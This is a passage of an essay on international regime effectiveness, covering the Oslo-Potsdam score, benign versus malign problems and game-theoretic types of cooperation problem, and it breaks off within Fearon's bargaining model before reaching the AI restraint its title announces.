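# Benign and malign problems in international cooperation, and where restraint of frontier AI falls

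## What is an international regime, and when does it count as effective?

States have signed thousands of agreements on problems that none of them can solve alone, such as polluted air, depleted fish stocks, tariff wars and nuclear arms. Some of these agreements work and some barely do, and political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why. One explanation is that success depends on the type of problem. In a benign problem, the parties' interests largely converge, so each has good reason to keep the agreement. In a malign problem, each party gains by defecting, or gains at the others' expense. The distinction comes mainly from research on environmental treaties, but it is relevant to any agreement between rivals, including proposed limits on the most capable AI systems. To test whether malign problems defeat cooperation, researchers first need a way to tell a successful agreement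 from a failed one, which is harder than it sounds.

These scholars compare international regimes. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, define regimes as social institutions made up of the principles, norms, rules, procedures and programs that states have agreed on for one issue area. A regime usually has a treaty at its centre. It differs from an international organisation, which has offices and staff, although many regimes set one up.

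The European regime on acid rain illustrates these parts. In 1979, governments on both sides of the Cold War signed the Geneva Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Its principle, meaning a shared belief about goals and causes, was that sulphur from one country's power stations damages another country's lakes and forests. Its norm was a general duty to limit such pollution, too loose for anyone to say exactly when a state had broken it. The Helsinki Sulphur Protocol of 1985 added a rule that each party must cut its sulphur emissions by 30 percent. The procedures included regular meetings and a joint monitoring programme.

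A signed text alone may achieve very little. Levy and his co-authors use the term "dead letter regimes" for cases where explicit rules exist but nobody expects the others to follow them. The many truces in Bosnia in the early 1990s come close to that. The opposite case is a tacit regime, such as the balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe, where states followed rules that nobody had written down.

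### From how regimes form to whether they work

In the 1980s most of this research was about how regimes form. Much of it grew out of a worry about the world economy. The United States had built a large part of the postwar order, but its relative dominance was shrinking, and nobody knew whether the institutions would last without it. Neorealists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states, thought the question was irrelevant, because if regimes only reflect power, they will collapse when power shifts, and how they formed explains little.

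One reply was that regimes last longer than this view predicts. As Levy and colleagues recount, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade regime, survived two economic crises and the relative decline of its sponsor, the United States. The Baltic environmental regime's consultative meetings all went ahead while East-West relations worsened between 1979 and 1984. But a regime can survive without having any effect, so answering the sceptics required evidence of effects, and the field turned to finding it during the 1990s. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, divide the history of the research into a phase on formation, a phase on implementation and compliance, and a return to the core question of whether regimes matter. They add that this return also had a practical motive, because governments had joined a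 great many regimes and had little idea which ones were worth the effort.

### Compliance, changed behaviour, solved problems

A regime can "work" in at least three senses. Compliance means that the parties' conduct matches the rules. Behavioural change means that states, and the firms and people under them, act differently because of the regime. Problem-solving means that the air gets cleaner or fish stocks recover, partly because of the regime. One can easily occur without another. For example, a state that would have cut its emissions anyway complies, but not because of the regime, while a state that makes a real effort and misses its target has changed its behaviour without complying.

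The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows that countries can comply with a treaty without solving the problem it addresses. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, checked the final figures for 2008 to 2012. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, nine emitted more than they had committed to, but they made up the difference through the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, which let countries acquire carbon units from elsewhere. Every party with a target therefore complied. Global emissions still kept rising, because the United States never ratified the treaty and China, like other developing countries, had no target under it.

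Whaling is an older but less clear example than Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes (1993) wrote in *On Compliance* that the parties to the whaling convention fully obeyed their quotas and that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. The quotas were too high, but Russian scientists later disclosed that Soviet fleets had also hidden very large illegal catches.

People ultimately care whether a regime solves the problem, but that is a poor thing to measure directly. The ozone layer takes decades to recover whatever governments do this year, and many other things affect the environment in the meantime. Helm and Sprinz therefore measure something between government decisions and environmental damage, usually the percentage by which countries cut their emissions. These cuts follow fairly directly from the decisions and have a known relation to the damage.

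### The two yardsticks and the Oslo-Potsdam score

The first standard for judging a result such as a 30 percent cut in emissions is the no-regime counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the regime. Comparing emissions before and after the regime is misleading because countries also cut pollution for other reasons, including new technology, public concern and, in Eastern Europe around 1990, economic collapse. Such comparisons can also understate a regime's effect. Levy and colleagues point out that GATT looks feeble if we consider only how slowly non-tariff barriers came down, but a good deal better if we ask what trade would have looked like without it.

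That yardstick measures whether the regime made a difference, but not how much remained to be done. For this, researchers use a second yardstick, the collective optimum, which is the outcome at which no party can gain more without another losing. The treaty's own target is a poor substitute because governments seldom accept targets they are unable or unwilling to meet, so the target already reflects what they were prepared to do. Helsinki's 30 percent applied to every party regardless of what the cuts would cost it, and nobody had shown that figure to be the best one. The optimum is also not simply zero damage. Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which would be good in principle but far too expensive.

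Arild Underdal, a political scientist in Oslo, proposed both yardsticks in 1992, and Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz, who worked at Potsdam, combined them into one number. Hence the name, the Oslo-Potsdam score:

**Effectiveness = (actual performance − no-regime outcome) ÷ (collective optimum − no-regime outcome)**

The score is what the regime added divided by what a perfect regime could have added. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved all it could.

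In an invented example, a group of countries cuts its sulphur emissions by 30 percent under a regime. Without the regime, it would have cut them by 10 percent, and the optimal cut is 60 percent. The regime's score is (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 0.4. If the treaty required a 30 percent cut, the countries complied fully, but the regime still achieved only two fifths of its potential. The table shows how the score changes with the other numbers.

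| Invented case | No-regime cut | Actual cut | Optimal cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Experts put the no-regime cut higher | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Experts put the optimum lower | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 |
| The treaty requires a 12% cut and all obey | 10% | 12% | 60% | 0.04 |

Helm and Sprinz also compute a sensitivity figure, the change in the score for each extra percentage point of actual cuts. It equals 1 divided by the denominator. In the starting case that is 0.02. Were the optimum only 10 points above the no-regime outcome, it would be 0.1, and a small mistake in the data could move a regime from mediocre to good. (The gap between the two yardsticks also tracks, roughly, how malign the problem is, since a malign problem leaves more for a regime to gain.)

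To estimate the no-regime outcome, Helm and Sprinz interviewed long-standing policy experts with a standard questionnaire and averaged their answers. They calculated the optimum as the cheapest way for all the countries together to deal with the pollution. They applied the method to two European treaties on air pollution and found that both had made a positive difference but fell well short of the optimum.

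### Can anyone estimate the yardsticks?

Oran Young, a co-author of the 1995 survey, criticized both ends of the scale in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). In theory, Helm and Sprinz had defined the no-regime outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Young objected that many games have several such equilibria, and that the theory does not always settle which one the players would reach. He also thought the concept described a worst case, with no cooperation at all, so any regime measured against it would look too good. Population, economic growth and technology also affect pollution independently of what governments negotiate, which makes the experts' guesses unreliable too.

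The optimum was open to dispute too, and Young called it an "essentially contested concept". An economist would stop cutting pollution when a further cut would cost more than it saves, while an ecologist might insist on keeping pollution below the level at which forests start to die. A score built on one goal also leaves out side effects and who pays, so a regime that did more harm than good overall could still score highly.

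Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, accepted the criticisms that there are often many equilibria and that no model includes every relevant force. They rejected the charge that their method assumes the worst case without a regime, because the experts in the studies knew how much countries had cooperated before the regime and took it into account. They defended the optimum by arguing that every evaluation rests on some standard, and that anyone who prefers another can use it in the same formula.

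Their main defence separates point predictions from directional ones. An expert panel may misjudge the no-regime outcome by ten points, but if it makes about the same error before and after a change in the rules, researchers can still tell whether the change helped. This is persuasive for one regime followed over time. It is weaker for comparisons between regimes, which a theory of benign and malign problems needs most, because specialists on tuna and specialists on sulphur may not err by the same amount in the same direction. Hovi and colleagues left open how far different estimation methods would agree, and recommended trying several on the same cases.

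The short rejoinder *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) calls the method imperfect and says Young seemed to find it fundamentally flawed. It also points out that most of the alternatives, such as tracing a regime's influence step by step through a case, can show whether the regime made a difference but not whether the problem is solved. Young still reprinted the formula in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011), describing it as conceptually attractive but hard to put into practice. That seems about right. The score is best read as a disciplined way of stating a judgement, and a difference of 0.1 between two regimes should not carry much weight.

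### Does good compliance mean good cooperation?

The yardsticks also help with a parallel argument about why states keep treaties. Chayes and Chayes hold that states seldom break them on purpose. Governments negotiate for years and can refuse to sign what doesn't suit them. Once a rule exists, officials follow it by routine, and recalculating the national interest every week would take a lot of work. The Chayeses cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases where a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply.

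When states fail to comply, Chayes and Chayes blame unclear wording, lack of capacity, or the years it takes for an economy to change. A government can stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulphur emissions it needs laws, inspectors, engineers and money, and it has to change what power companies and drivers do. Sanctions do little to solve these problems, so this "managerial" school recommends technical aid, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about who is doing what. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and they treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption, chosen because it is useful.

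Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that this proves little. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in the district that cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't notice that the unrehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with, so the important measure is a treaty's depth of cooperation, the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. The last row of the table above is a shallow treaty, which all its members obey while changing their behavior very little.

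They support this with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Both gain from mutual cuts, but each can gain more for a while by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side punishes cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the payoffs they chose, but they expect deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement wherever states are tempted to cheat.

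The historical record partly fits this argument. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms treaty, let both superpowers increase their weapons by 50 to 70 percent, much as they already planned. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators close to automatic. But the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement, and Downs and colleagues admit that such cases are awkward for them. They answer that the Soviet system was disappearing, so past Soviet conduct is a bad guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They may be right, but their argument depends heavily on the no-regime counterfactual, because calling a treaty shallow means claiming to know what states would have done without it. Young thought nobody could estimate that well, and Downs and his co-authors concede that their own measure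 of it is crude.

Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and tankers went far over the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits openness, because inspectors can see a ship's tanks but can hardly ever see a discharge at night. Downs and his colleagues point out that ports could now detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The two changes came together, so this case cannot separate their effects.

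The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both say that governments water down a treaty when they doubt that others will comply. But Chayes and Chayes think a loose agreement may be the start of a more serious effort, while Downs and his co-authors expect it to stay loose until somebody is willing to punish cheating. Researchers disagree about which pattern the Mediterranean Action Plan, a regional agreement against marine pollution, fits. Levy and colleagues list it among the regimes that began with grossly inadequate measures and grew stronger. Downs and colleagues, writing a year later, call it an embarrassing failure, with more pollution than before and widely ignored limits on drift nets. Disagreements like this are one reason researchers went on to build databases in which specialists answer the same questions about many regimes.

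## What makes a problem malign or benign?

A fair comparison of regimes must account for how hard each problem was. Otherwise, a regime that solved an easy problem will look better than one that partly solved a hard one. Underdal set out an influential way of grading difficulty in "One Question, Two Answers" (2002), a chapter of *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* by Miles, Andresen and colleagues.

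Underdal reasoned that a problem can be hard because people do not understand it (uncertainty, or intellectual malignancy) or because they understand it and want incompatible things (political malignancy). Scholars usually mean the political kind when they call a problem malign. A problem is perfectly benign if all the parties rank the possible outcomes in the same order, and it becomes more malign as their preferences move apart. In Underdal's account, political malignancy has three components: incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages, of which incongruity matters most.

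### Incongruity

Incongruity is the gap between what is best for one actor and what is best for the group. Suppose five states share a lake, and one of them could build a water treatment plant that costs 10 and brings benefits worth 25, shared equally among the five. The builder would pay 10 and get back only 5, so it declines, although the group as a whole would have gained 15. It declines because it counts all of the cost and only a fifth of the benefit, not because any of the states is hostile or confused.

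Now let every state have the option of building a plant on the same terms. If all five build, each pays 10 and receives 25, for a net gain of 15. But a state that stays out while the other four build receives 20 and pays nothing. Staying out is worth 5 more whatever the others do, so nobody builds, and everyone ends up with zero. (This is a collaboration problem, in which each party gains by defecting even while the others keep the agreement.)

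The cause is an externality, an effect of one actor's decision that falls on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of its calculation. It stops a state from building the plant only when the state's own share of the benefit is less than the cost. Since the plant costs 10 and produces a total benefit of 25, a state that captured more than 40 percent of the benefit would build it alone. If the plant cost 4, each of the five states would build one out of self-interest, and there would be nothing to negotiate.

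Competition is the other source of incongruity. Suppose the five states' factories sell to the same customers, and running the plant slows the builder's production. The builder loses sales worth 8, and its four neighbours pick up 2 each. The group still gains 15, because the lost and gained sales cancel out, but the builder now loses 13 (5 − 10 − 8) while each neighbour gains 7. Competition therefore gives a state a reason to hope that its neighbours take on the costs and it doesn't, whereas an externality alone gives it a reason to ignore their welfare.

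In the extreme case, one state's gain is another's loss, so there is no joint gain. If the five states are dividing a fixed catch of 25 tonnes of fish, every extra tonne for one is a tonne less for the others. Something similar happens if two of the lake states are rivals who care only about relative gains, meaning gains measured against each other's. If everyone builds and both rivals gain 15, neither has moved ahead, so neither sees any point in the deal.

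Pure contests like these are an exception to the rough rule that a regime can achieve more when the problem is more malign. Every division of a fixed catch is already a collective optimum, so the denominator of the Oslo-Potsdam formula is zero. Most real disputes combine a contest over shares with a chance for joint gains. Fishing states, for example, argue over their shares of a catch that they could also enlarge over time by all fishing less.

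### Asymmetry and cumulative cleavages

The lake states are all in the same position, since each both pollutes and suffers from pollution. States on a river are in different positions, which is called asymmetry. Suppose a plant costs the upstream state 10 and all 25 of the benefit goes to the states downstream. The upstream state then loses 10 by building, compared with 5 for a lake state. It also gains nothing from a promise of restraint in return, because the downstream states' pollution never reaches it. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions* (2020), report that negotiations go more easily among states that both cause a problem and suffer from it than between upstream polluters and downstream victims. If the downstream states paid the upstream state between 10 and 25 to build the plant, everyone on the river would be better off, but the victims would be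 paying the polluter.

Cleavages are the lines along which parties divide, and they are cumulative when the same parties oppose each other on issue after issue. Suppose the lake states are also negotiating over fishing rights and shipping fees. If the same two states stand to lose on all three issues, they have nothing to trade and little reason to keep negotiating. If different states stand to lose on each issue, a government can give way on fishing rights in return for a concession on shipping fees.

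The European acid rain talks had cleavages of this milder, crosscutting kind. East and West were divided over nearly everything else, but Western countries disagreed among themselves about sulphur. Norway and Sweden wanted cuts in the pollution they received from Britain, and the Soviet Union signed the 1985 sulphur protocol that Britain refused to sign.

*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) shows how an index can combine these parts into one number, using data from the Oslo-Seattle Project, the research behind the 2002 book. The project's coders rated each problem from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). The index adds scores for asymmetry and cumulative cleavages only if a problem is rated 3 or 4. This makes sense, because an uneven split of the benefits does little harm if every state wants to act anyway.

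### Malignancy and uncertainty are separate

Since a problem can be malign, poorly understood, both or neither, there are four combinations.

| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | Two ships meeting head-on, which both turn to starboard under an international rule | Joint American and Soviet research on predicting earthquakes, from 1972 |
| **Malign** | Salt from French mines in the Rhine | High-seas fishing of a stock whose size scientists dispute |

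The Rhine case shows that research does not always settle a dispute. Everyone knew that the salt in the river came from potash mines in Alsace, and the salt harmed Dutch waterworks and growers downstream. In 1976 the Netherlands agreed to pay about a third of the cost of keeping the salt out of the water, but the treaty did not take effect until 1985.

The earthquake research is the reverse. The two governments had thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against each other, yet neither lost anything if the other learned to predict its own earthquakes. Their difficulty was that they had no method that worked. So malignancy is a property of the particular problem, and even bitter rivals can share a benign one.

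High-seas fisheries combine a collaboration problem with scientific uncertainty. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, describes overfishing as close to the textbook case of a collaboration problem. Scientists are also unsure how fish populations grow and what quota would be right, and Mitchell expects this uncertainty to affect which limits governments accept and how much they then cut their catch.

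In practice the two dimensions influence each other. Mitchell and his co-authors observe that on climate change, scientific uncertainty depends as much on politics, and on who bears the costs, as on the science. A government that would have to pay for action has a reason to dwell on the gaps in the evidence, so a malign problem can look less well understood than it is. Oran Young has argued elsewhere that uncertainty can also help cooperation, because a government that cannot tell whether it will win or lose under a rule has a reason to want a fair one. Cooperation can also succeed before scientists have resolved their doubts. Mitchell and his co-authors give the ozone talks as an example, and stress the role of Mostafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme.

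### Sorting problems by the kind of conflict

Writing in 1990 about agreements between East and West, Volker Rittberger and Michael Zürn classified conflicts by what is in dispute. In a conflict over values, the parties disagree about what is right. In a conflict over means, they share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Otherwise they want the same scarce good, which they may assess absolutely or relatively. An absolutely assessed good, such as grain, is worth the same to its owner however much others have. A relatively assessed good, such as military strength, is valuable only to someone who has more of it than others. Rittberger and Zürn expected regimes to form most easily over absolutely assessed goods and least easily over values, with means and relatively assessed goods in between.

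Relatively assessed goods correspond to competition in Underdal's concept. Scholars disagree about how common these goods are, and Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, in *Theories of international regimes* (1997), trace the disagreement to different assumptions about states. Realists think that states generally care about relative gains because no higher authority protects them from one another. Neoliberals, who explain regimes by states' common interests, assume that each state cares only about its own gains. If the realists are right, almost every problem between states is at least somewhat malign. Rittberger and Zürn treat concern for relative gains as depending on the good in question, which fits the earthquake research better.

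Conflicts over values are harder to place in Underdal's scheme. In 1982 the members of the whaling treaty adopted a ban on commercial whaling, though most whaling states opposed it. Some opponents of whaling would object to killing whales even if the stocks could easily sustain it. A malignancy rating can reflect this clash of preferences, but the usual remedies for incongruity, such as inspections or payments, do not address the disagreement over values.

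In *Bringing the Environment Back In* (2022), Cashore and Bernstein raise a related worry that the metaphor of the commons has spread too widely in environmental research. A commons is a resource that its users deplete although they would all like to keep using it. It is only one of four conceptions of environmental problems that Cashore and Bernstein distinguish, partly by whether each emphasises economic welfare. Underdal's incongruity can in principle include any preference that governments hold, but worked examples like the lake make it easy to forget preferences that have no price.

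### Mitchell's four groups of variables

Mitchell had the more practical aim of finding categories specific enough to predict both how states will behave and what kind of treaty they will write. He settled on incentives, capacities, information and norms, but said these do not cover everything.

| Group | What varies | What Mitchell expects in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Whether states only need to coordinate, gain by defecting, or sit upstream and downstream of one another | Sanctions where states gain by defecting, rewards where some are upstream |
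| Capacities | Whether states have the money, staff and technology to do what they promise | Financial and technical help |
| Information | How well states understand the problem, and how easily they can see what others do | Scientific bodies where knowledge is poor, careful monitoring where conduct is hard to see |
| Norms | Whether people already condemn the harmful behaviour | Deeper requirements where they do |

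Political malignancy belongs almost entirely in the row on incentives, and uncertainty covers half of the row on information. Underdal's concept does not separately include the other half, whether states can observe each other's conduct, although it made a great difference in the case of oil tankers. The concept also leaves out capacities and norms, so a problem can be hard without being malign. For example, a poor country that would profit from protecting its wildlife, because tourists pay to see it, may still fail for lack of rangers and money.

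Mitchell and Underdal use the word "capacity" differently. Mitchell means the ability of individual states to carry out what they agreed. Underdal's "problem-solving capacity" means what is available for dealing with the problem jointly: the institutional setting, the distribution of power among the parties, and informal leadership. He treats it as a separate cause of success, not as part of the problem.

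### Is one score enough?

Mitchell objects that Underdal's single scale from benign to malign helps a researcher judge how hard a problem is but loses the detail needed to predict how states will design a treaty. For example, a coder could reasonably give both the lake and the river a 4, but the two problems need different treaties. The lake states need some way to detect and penalise a member that skips building its plant. On the river, a threat to stop cooperating would achieve nothing, because the upstream state gains nothing from cooperation until somebody pays it.

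According to Mitchell, Underdal acknowledged that the distinction between benign and malign problems is simple but defended it on empirical grounds. His position is understandable, because the Oslo-Seattle Project has only 37 cases for studying effectiveness. Describing each problem by five yes-or-no features would give 32 possible combinations, or roughly one case for each. Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson, who led another large comparison of treaties, listed at least sixteen features, and sixteen yes-or-no features would give 65,536 combinations. With so few cases, researchers have to merge some variables if they want to use statistics.

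However, merging components into one index may hide the opposite results they give separately. For a second collection, the International Regimes Database, Breitmeier and colleagues measure malignancy by adding two ratings, one for incentives to disobey the rules and one for how incompatible the parties' interests were. When they measured malignancy by incompatible interests alone, they found that having powerful pushers, the parties that press for stronger rules, helped more if the problem was malign. A footnote adds that the pattern reverses when malignancy is measured by incentives to disobey the rules.

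Mitchell proposes instead to compare treaties whose problems are as similar as possible, such as the agreements on high-seas tuna. States have negotiated eight of these and brought six into force. All of them deal with a similar temptation to overfish, so differences in their results are more likely to come from their rules. However, a finding about tuna may not hold for other problems. Which approach is better depends on the question, since a single score is enough to test whether cooperation fails more often on malign problems, but someone choosing between penalties and payments needs the separate variables.

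### Do coders judge with hindsight?

The coders also know how each case turned out. They may rate the ozone problem as benign because they remember the treaty as a success, and whaling as malign because they know that whale stocks collapsed. If they did this consistently, the data would show that regimes tend to fail on malign problems only because of how the cases were coded.

The Oslo-Seattle instructions offer some protection against hindsight. Under them, coders rate the problem as the parties themselves perceived it, which in principle excludes anything that came out later. But the coders relied on case studies that the project's own team had written knowing the results. Breitmeier and his co-authors compared the malignancy scores of regimes that appear in both databases, leaving out those that the same person had coded for both, and found no systematic difference. This is reassuring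 about careless or eccentric coding but less so about hindsight, because both groups of experts could look back on the same history.

In the Oslo-Seattle data, malignancy alone is only weakly associated with failure. The association would have been strong if coders had rated problems as malign because efforts to solve them had failed, so its weakness is the best evidence against that suspicion. Hindsight could still have distorted some individual ratings, especially for famous cases.

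A coder also has to decide which remedy the rating assumes. The temptation to cheat changed when governments moved from limiting tankers' discharges to requiring separate ballast tanks, so a rating for "oil pollution" means little unless it specifies the rule and the date. Researchers can reduce both difficulties by basing the rating on what people could have estimated at the time, such as what each state would pay under the proposed measure and what it would lose if nobody acted.

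## How do coordination and collaboration problems differ?

Equally hard problems can need different treaties, as the lake and the river do, so some scholars sort problems by the game that states are playing. A game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. An influential way of sorting problems by game comes from a 1982 article that Stein (1990) reprinted in *Why Nations Cooperate*.

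Stein begins with cases where states need no regime because each gets what it most wants by acting alone, as with some disaster relief. States have a reason to decide jointly only when separate decisions could leave them worse off. They need coordination in a dilemma of common aversions, where they all want to avoid some outcome, such as a mid-air collision, but must settle on the same one of several ways to avoid it. They need collaboration in a dilemma of common interests, where they would all prefer some outcome to the one they are heading for, such as low tariffs instead of a trade war, but each gains by departing from the outcome they prefer.

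*Interests, power, and multilateralism* (Martin 1992) distinguishes four types of cooperation problem: coordination, collaboration, assurance and suasion. The tables here use invented payoffs that rank the outcomes in the same order as Aggarwal and Dupont's *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

### Coordination

Suppose two neighbouring countries want trains to cross their border, but each would prefer that both countries use its own track gauge (the distance between the rails).

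| | B uses A's gauge | B uses B's gauge |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's gauge** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's gauge** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once two countries have matched their railway gauges, neither gains by changing alone. The agreement only has to supply a focal rule, which everybody expects everybody else to follow. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization requires flight control centres to have enough English speakers on duty to direct foreign pilots who don't speak the local language. A pilot gains nothing by secretly breaking this rule, so it needs little policing. Martin thought multilateral institutions could work well for coordination problems like this, but not for collaboration problems.

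In a coordination problem, the difficulty is choosing the rule. Stein compares this to a crossroads, where the rule could be that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens or that the car on the right goes first. He calls the first kind of rule "coordination for the powerful", because the same party always gets its way. A state that resents the rule will break it openly, accepting some harm to itself, to push the others towards a different one.

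A problem can change type, as happened with radio frequencies. For years countries took unused frequencies and registered them. As the number of states grew and the band filled up, some newcomers stopped seeing interference as the worst outcome. They preferred a jammed signal to none, since the other broadcaster might eventually give up, so a rule of first come, first served no longer satisfied them.

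### Assurance

In an assurance problem, both sides want the same outcome but each worries about what the other will do. The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters wait on opposite sides of a wood for a stag they can only catch together. Either could shoot a hare instead, but the noise would keep the stag in hiding. In the table, restraint means waiting for the stag and defecting means shooting a hare.

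| | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4p to A, and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p + 2. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, so p has to be at least two thirds. If A thinks the chances are even, it will defect and shoot the hare, although both hunters would prefer the stag.

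The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for restraining alone were 1 instead of 0, an even chance would be enough. If the payoff for defecting alone were 3.5 instead of 3, A would need to put the chance at 80 percent.

Stein doubts that states need a regime for assurance problems, because two players who know each other's preferences will both choose the outcome they like best. He notes that some states extradite criminals on an informal promise of reciprocity while others insist on a treaty, which provides only assurance. Martin and Zürn take these problems more seriously. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) write in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* that such cooperation can fail if one state wrongly believes that the other would rather cheat, or does not trust the other to act rationally.

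The arithmetic supports Martin and Zürn. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B would rather cheat, p cannot be higher than 60 percent, and A defects even if B would in fact rather cooperate. Stein's argument works only if states can see each other's preferences, which is a demanding condition for rivals. They need an agreement to provide reassurance, meaning information that makes each side's intentions easier to read. Zürn's example is the arrangements by which the superpowers tried to prevent an accidental war. Neither wanted one, but both were too secretive for either to be sure of the other's intentions.

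### Collaboration

Now raise the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 5 and leave the other numbers as they were.

| | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now gets 1 more by defecting if B restrains itself, and 2 more if B defects. Trust no longer helps, because A would defect even if it were certain B would restrain itself. Both defect and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the five lake states that each declined to build a treatment plant faced a version of it with more players.

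Stein's examples include the SALT agreements on nuclear arms and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the coffee market. Like the lake states, the parties need monitoring and sanctions, and their agreement must also define cheating precisely. Such agreements therefore tend to be longer and more formal than one on railway gauges.

### When does repetition help?

States usually deal with each other more than once, so a state that cheats today may face retaliation tomorrow. One well-known form is tit-for-tat, doing whatever the other side did last time. A harsher policy is to defect forever after the first violation. With the payoffs above, A would then gain 1 in the first round by cheating and lose 2 in every later round. Suppose A values each round at a fraction d of the round before. The later losses are worth 2d ÷ (1 − d), which at least equals the gain of 1 if d is a third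 or more, so even a fairly impatient state would keep the agreement.

Slow detection makes this harder. If B takes n rounds to notice the cheating, dⁿ has to be at least a third, so d must be at least about 0.58 for two rounds and about 0.80 for five.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds the same pattern in a more general model. States can enforce an agreement more easily if they are patient, can detect cheating quickly, would gain little from it and would lose a lot if cooperation broke down. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the party with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 met these conditions well, because each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric tests and resume its own in response.

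Retaliation fails if nobody can see the cheating. It also fails if one successful defection leaves the victim unable to respond. Fearon's example is a civil war settlement, where a faction that gains control of the state can permanently weaken its opponents. Stein thinks international politics in general is similar, because states can disappear and often face stakes so high that they will not risk being exploited even once.

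A known end date can also undermine cooperation. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides expect it there. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fearon gives this argument little weight because it fails if the two sides aren't sure which round is the last.

### Suasion

In a suasion problem, one state wants the result enough to act alone if it has to, so the others can leave the work to it. During the Cold War the United States wanted to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. A European ally could profit from selling to the East without upsetting the military balance, as long as the Americans kept their own controls.

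| | Ally controls exports | Ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| **US controls exports** | 6, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **US sells** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better with controls whatever the ally does, and the ally knows this, so it sells. An American threat to drop the controls would not be believable. But if the United States paid the ally 2 for controlling its exports, the ally would end up with 5 and the United States with 4, and both would be better off than before. In practice Washington linked export controls to Marshall Plan aid, its money for rebuilding Western Europe. A suasion agreement therefore needs compensation, or a threat to withdraw some other benefit. It also needs monitoring, because the ally would still like to take the money and sell. (An upstream polluter is in much the same position as the ally.)

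Two sides can sometimes resolve a pair of suasion problems by trading a concession on one for a concession on the other. Hasenclever and colleagues cite the status of Berlin and trade between the two Germanies, which negotiators deliberately linked. A different side was dissatisfied in each.

Zürn expected regimes to form most readily in assurance problems, followed by coordination, collaboration and suasion problems. Bernhard Zangl reached a similar ranking by counting the further problems each type creates. By his account, assurance creates none, coordination leaves the parties to argue over who gets the better terms, collaboration mainly requires monitoring and sanctions, and suasion involves all three difficulties. A research team in Tübingen studied thirteen issues, most of them between East and West, and found that the type of game helped explain whether a regime formed. The sample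 was small, and all thirteen issues eventually got a regime, so the study provides little evidence about outright failure.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Fearon objects to sorting problems into these two categories because most attempts at cooperation involve both choosing terms and preventing cheating. Governments can write an arms or trade treaty in many ways, they disagree about which is best, and they have to settle that before there is anything to enforce. The prisoner's dilemma table leaves out this dispute because it has only one way to cooperate.

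His model has two stages. First, two states choose between a deal that favours one of them and a deal that favours the other. Each can hold out in the hope that the other gives in, and until one does, both bear the cost of having no agreement. Then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they chose. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is

**Delay = g ÷ (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))**

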